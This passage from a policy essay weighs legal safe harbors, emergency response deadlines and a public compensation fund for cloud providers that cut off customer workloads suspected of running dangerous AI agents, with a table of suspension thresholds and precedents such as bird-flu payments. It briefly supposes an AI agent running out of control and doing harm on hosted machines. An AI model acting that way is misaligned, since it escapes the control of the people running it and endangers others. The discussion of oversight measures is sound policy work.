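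A safe harbor affects whether a provider cuts off a workload, but not how quickly it notices a problem. It would probably have protected Modal if the company had isolated its customer's sandbox on July 9, 2026, but there is no sign that Modal knew about the attack that day. Lawmakers could therefore offer the protection only to providers that staff an emergency line at all hours and decide how to respond to credible reports within, say, an hour. European hosting companies must already remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

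This condition, which requires a provider to answer the phone and examine the evidence, would be safer than a general duty to cut off dangerous workloads because it doesn't push the provider toward either suspending or waiting. Under a general duty, a provider that reasonably decided to wait could be fined if the agent later did harm, so it would tend to suspend customers whenever it was unsure.

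### How much protection is enough?

The earlier formula for a provider's threshold, *c* / (*c* + *h*), can show how strong the protection should be. The table varies *c*, the provider's own cost from a mistaken cutoff, and keeps *h*, its own cost from failing to stop an attack, at $1 million. As before, an attack would do $1 billion of damage and a mistaken cutoff would cost the customer $10 million. The last two columns are for cases in which the probability of an attack is exactly at the threshold.

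| Provider's cost of a mistake | It acts above | Innocent customers cut off per real attack | Their total loss per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 67% | 0.5 | $5 million |
| $1.5 million | 60% | 0.7 | $7 million |
| $100,000 | 9% | 10 | $100 million |
| $10,000 | 1% | 100 | $1 billion |
| Nothing | 0% | No limit | No limit |

Reducing the provider's cost from $2 million to $100,000 lowers its threshold from 67% to about 9%. The provider might then suspend ten innocent customers for every real attack it stops, but their combined loss would be a tenth of the damage prevented. At a cost of $10,000, the provider's threshold matches society's, and the customers' losses equal the damage prevented.

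A provider that pays nothing for wrongful suspensions has no reason to leave any suspicious machine running. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 0.01% chance of hosting such an attack. The provider might suspend all of them. On average, this would prevent one attack and $1 billion of damage, but cost innocent customers about $100 billion.

By itself, immunity from lawsuits would move the provider only to the table's second row, because most of its cost is lost business. To get near 9%, a law would also have to reduce that loss. Quick reviews, fair compensation, and a public finding that the provider had acted reasonably could help.

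The table also shows why the trigger should be narrow. A 9% threshold makes sense when the possible damage is $1 billion, but not when the suspect is a cryptocurrency miner who might do $10,000 of damage. A safe harbor that covered every breach of a provider's rules would reduce liability for needless cutoffs without preventing much harm.

### Paying customers who were wrongly cut off

Immunity alone leaves the loss with the innocent customer, who can no longer sue. A public fund could pay most of it. In the same example, the provider might pay 1% of the customer's $10 million loss ($100,000), and the fund would pay up to $9.9 million. The provider would still have a reason to be careful, and the customer might be less likely to leave.

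The United States already compensates farmers in a similar way. When officials destroy a flock to stop bird flu, the Department of Agriculture pays the farmer for the birds, but not for any that have already died of the disease, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early. A cloud fund could likewise reward early action by paying customers in full only if they cooperated promptly with the investigation.

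The Constitution doesn't guarantee such payments. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe oil companies compensation for facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed so that Japanese forces couldn't use them. Congress would have to create the fund and decide who pays into it. A levy on large cloud companies and AI developers would be fairer than general taxes, since their customers benefit most from the computing power that makes these emergencies possible.

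Measuring the losses would be difficult. If the fund excluded lost profits, as many cloud contracts do, it would pay little to the businesses that suffered most, but paying for every sale customers claimed to have lost would encourage them to exaggerate. The fund could instead pay a fixed share of the customer's average income for each hour offline, up to a limit, based on tax or accounting records. Leaving perhaps a tenth of the loss uncovered would still give customers some reason to keep a backup provider.

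The fund should pay less, or nothing, to customers who caused the alarm. A security researcher who attacked test machines without warning the provider has a weaker claim than a company in Railway's position. A customer whose agent really was out of control has no claim to compensation for the cutoff, even if the agent had not yet harmed anyone.

When an official orders a mistaken cutoff, the government should pay the provider's share of the cost too. Otherwise, an official could order a cutoff to avoid the political risk of delay and leave others to pay for it. If the government had to pay, officials would have a reason to ask for a narrower cutoff, such as suspending one account instead of withdrawing a model from everyone.
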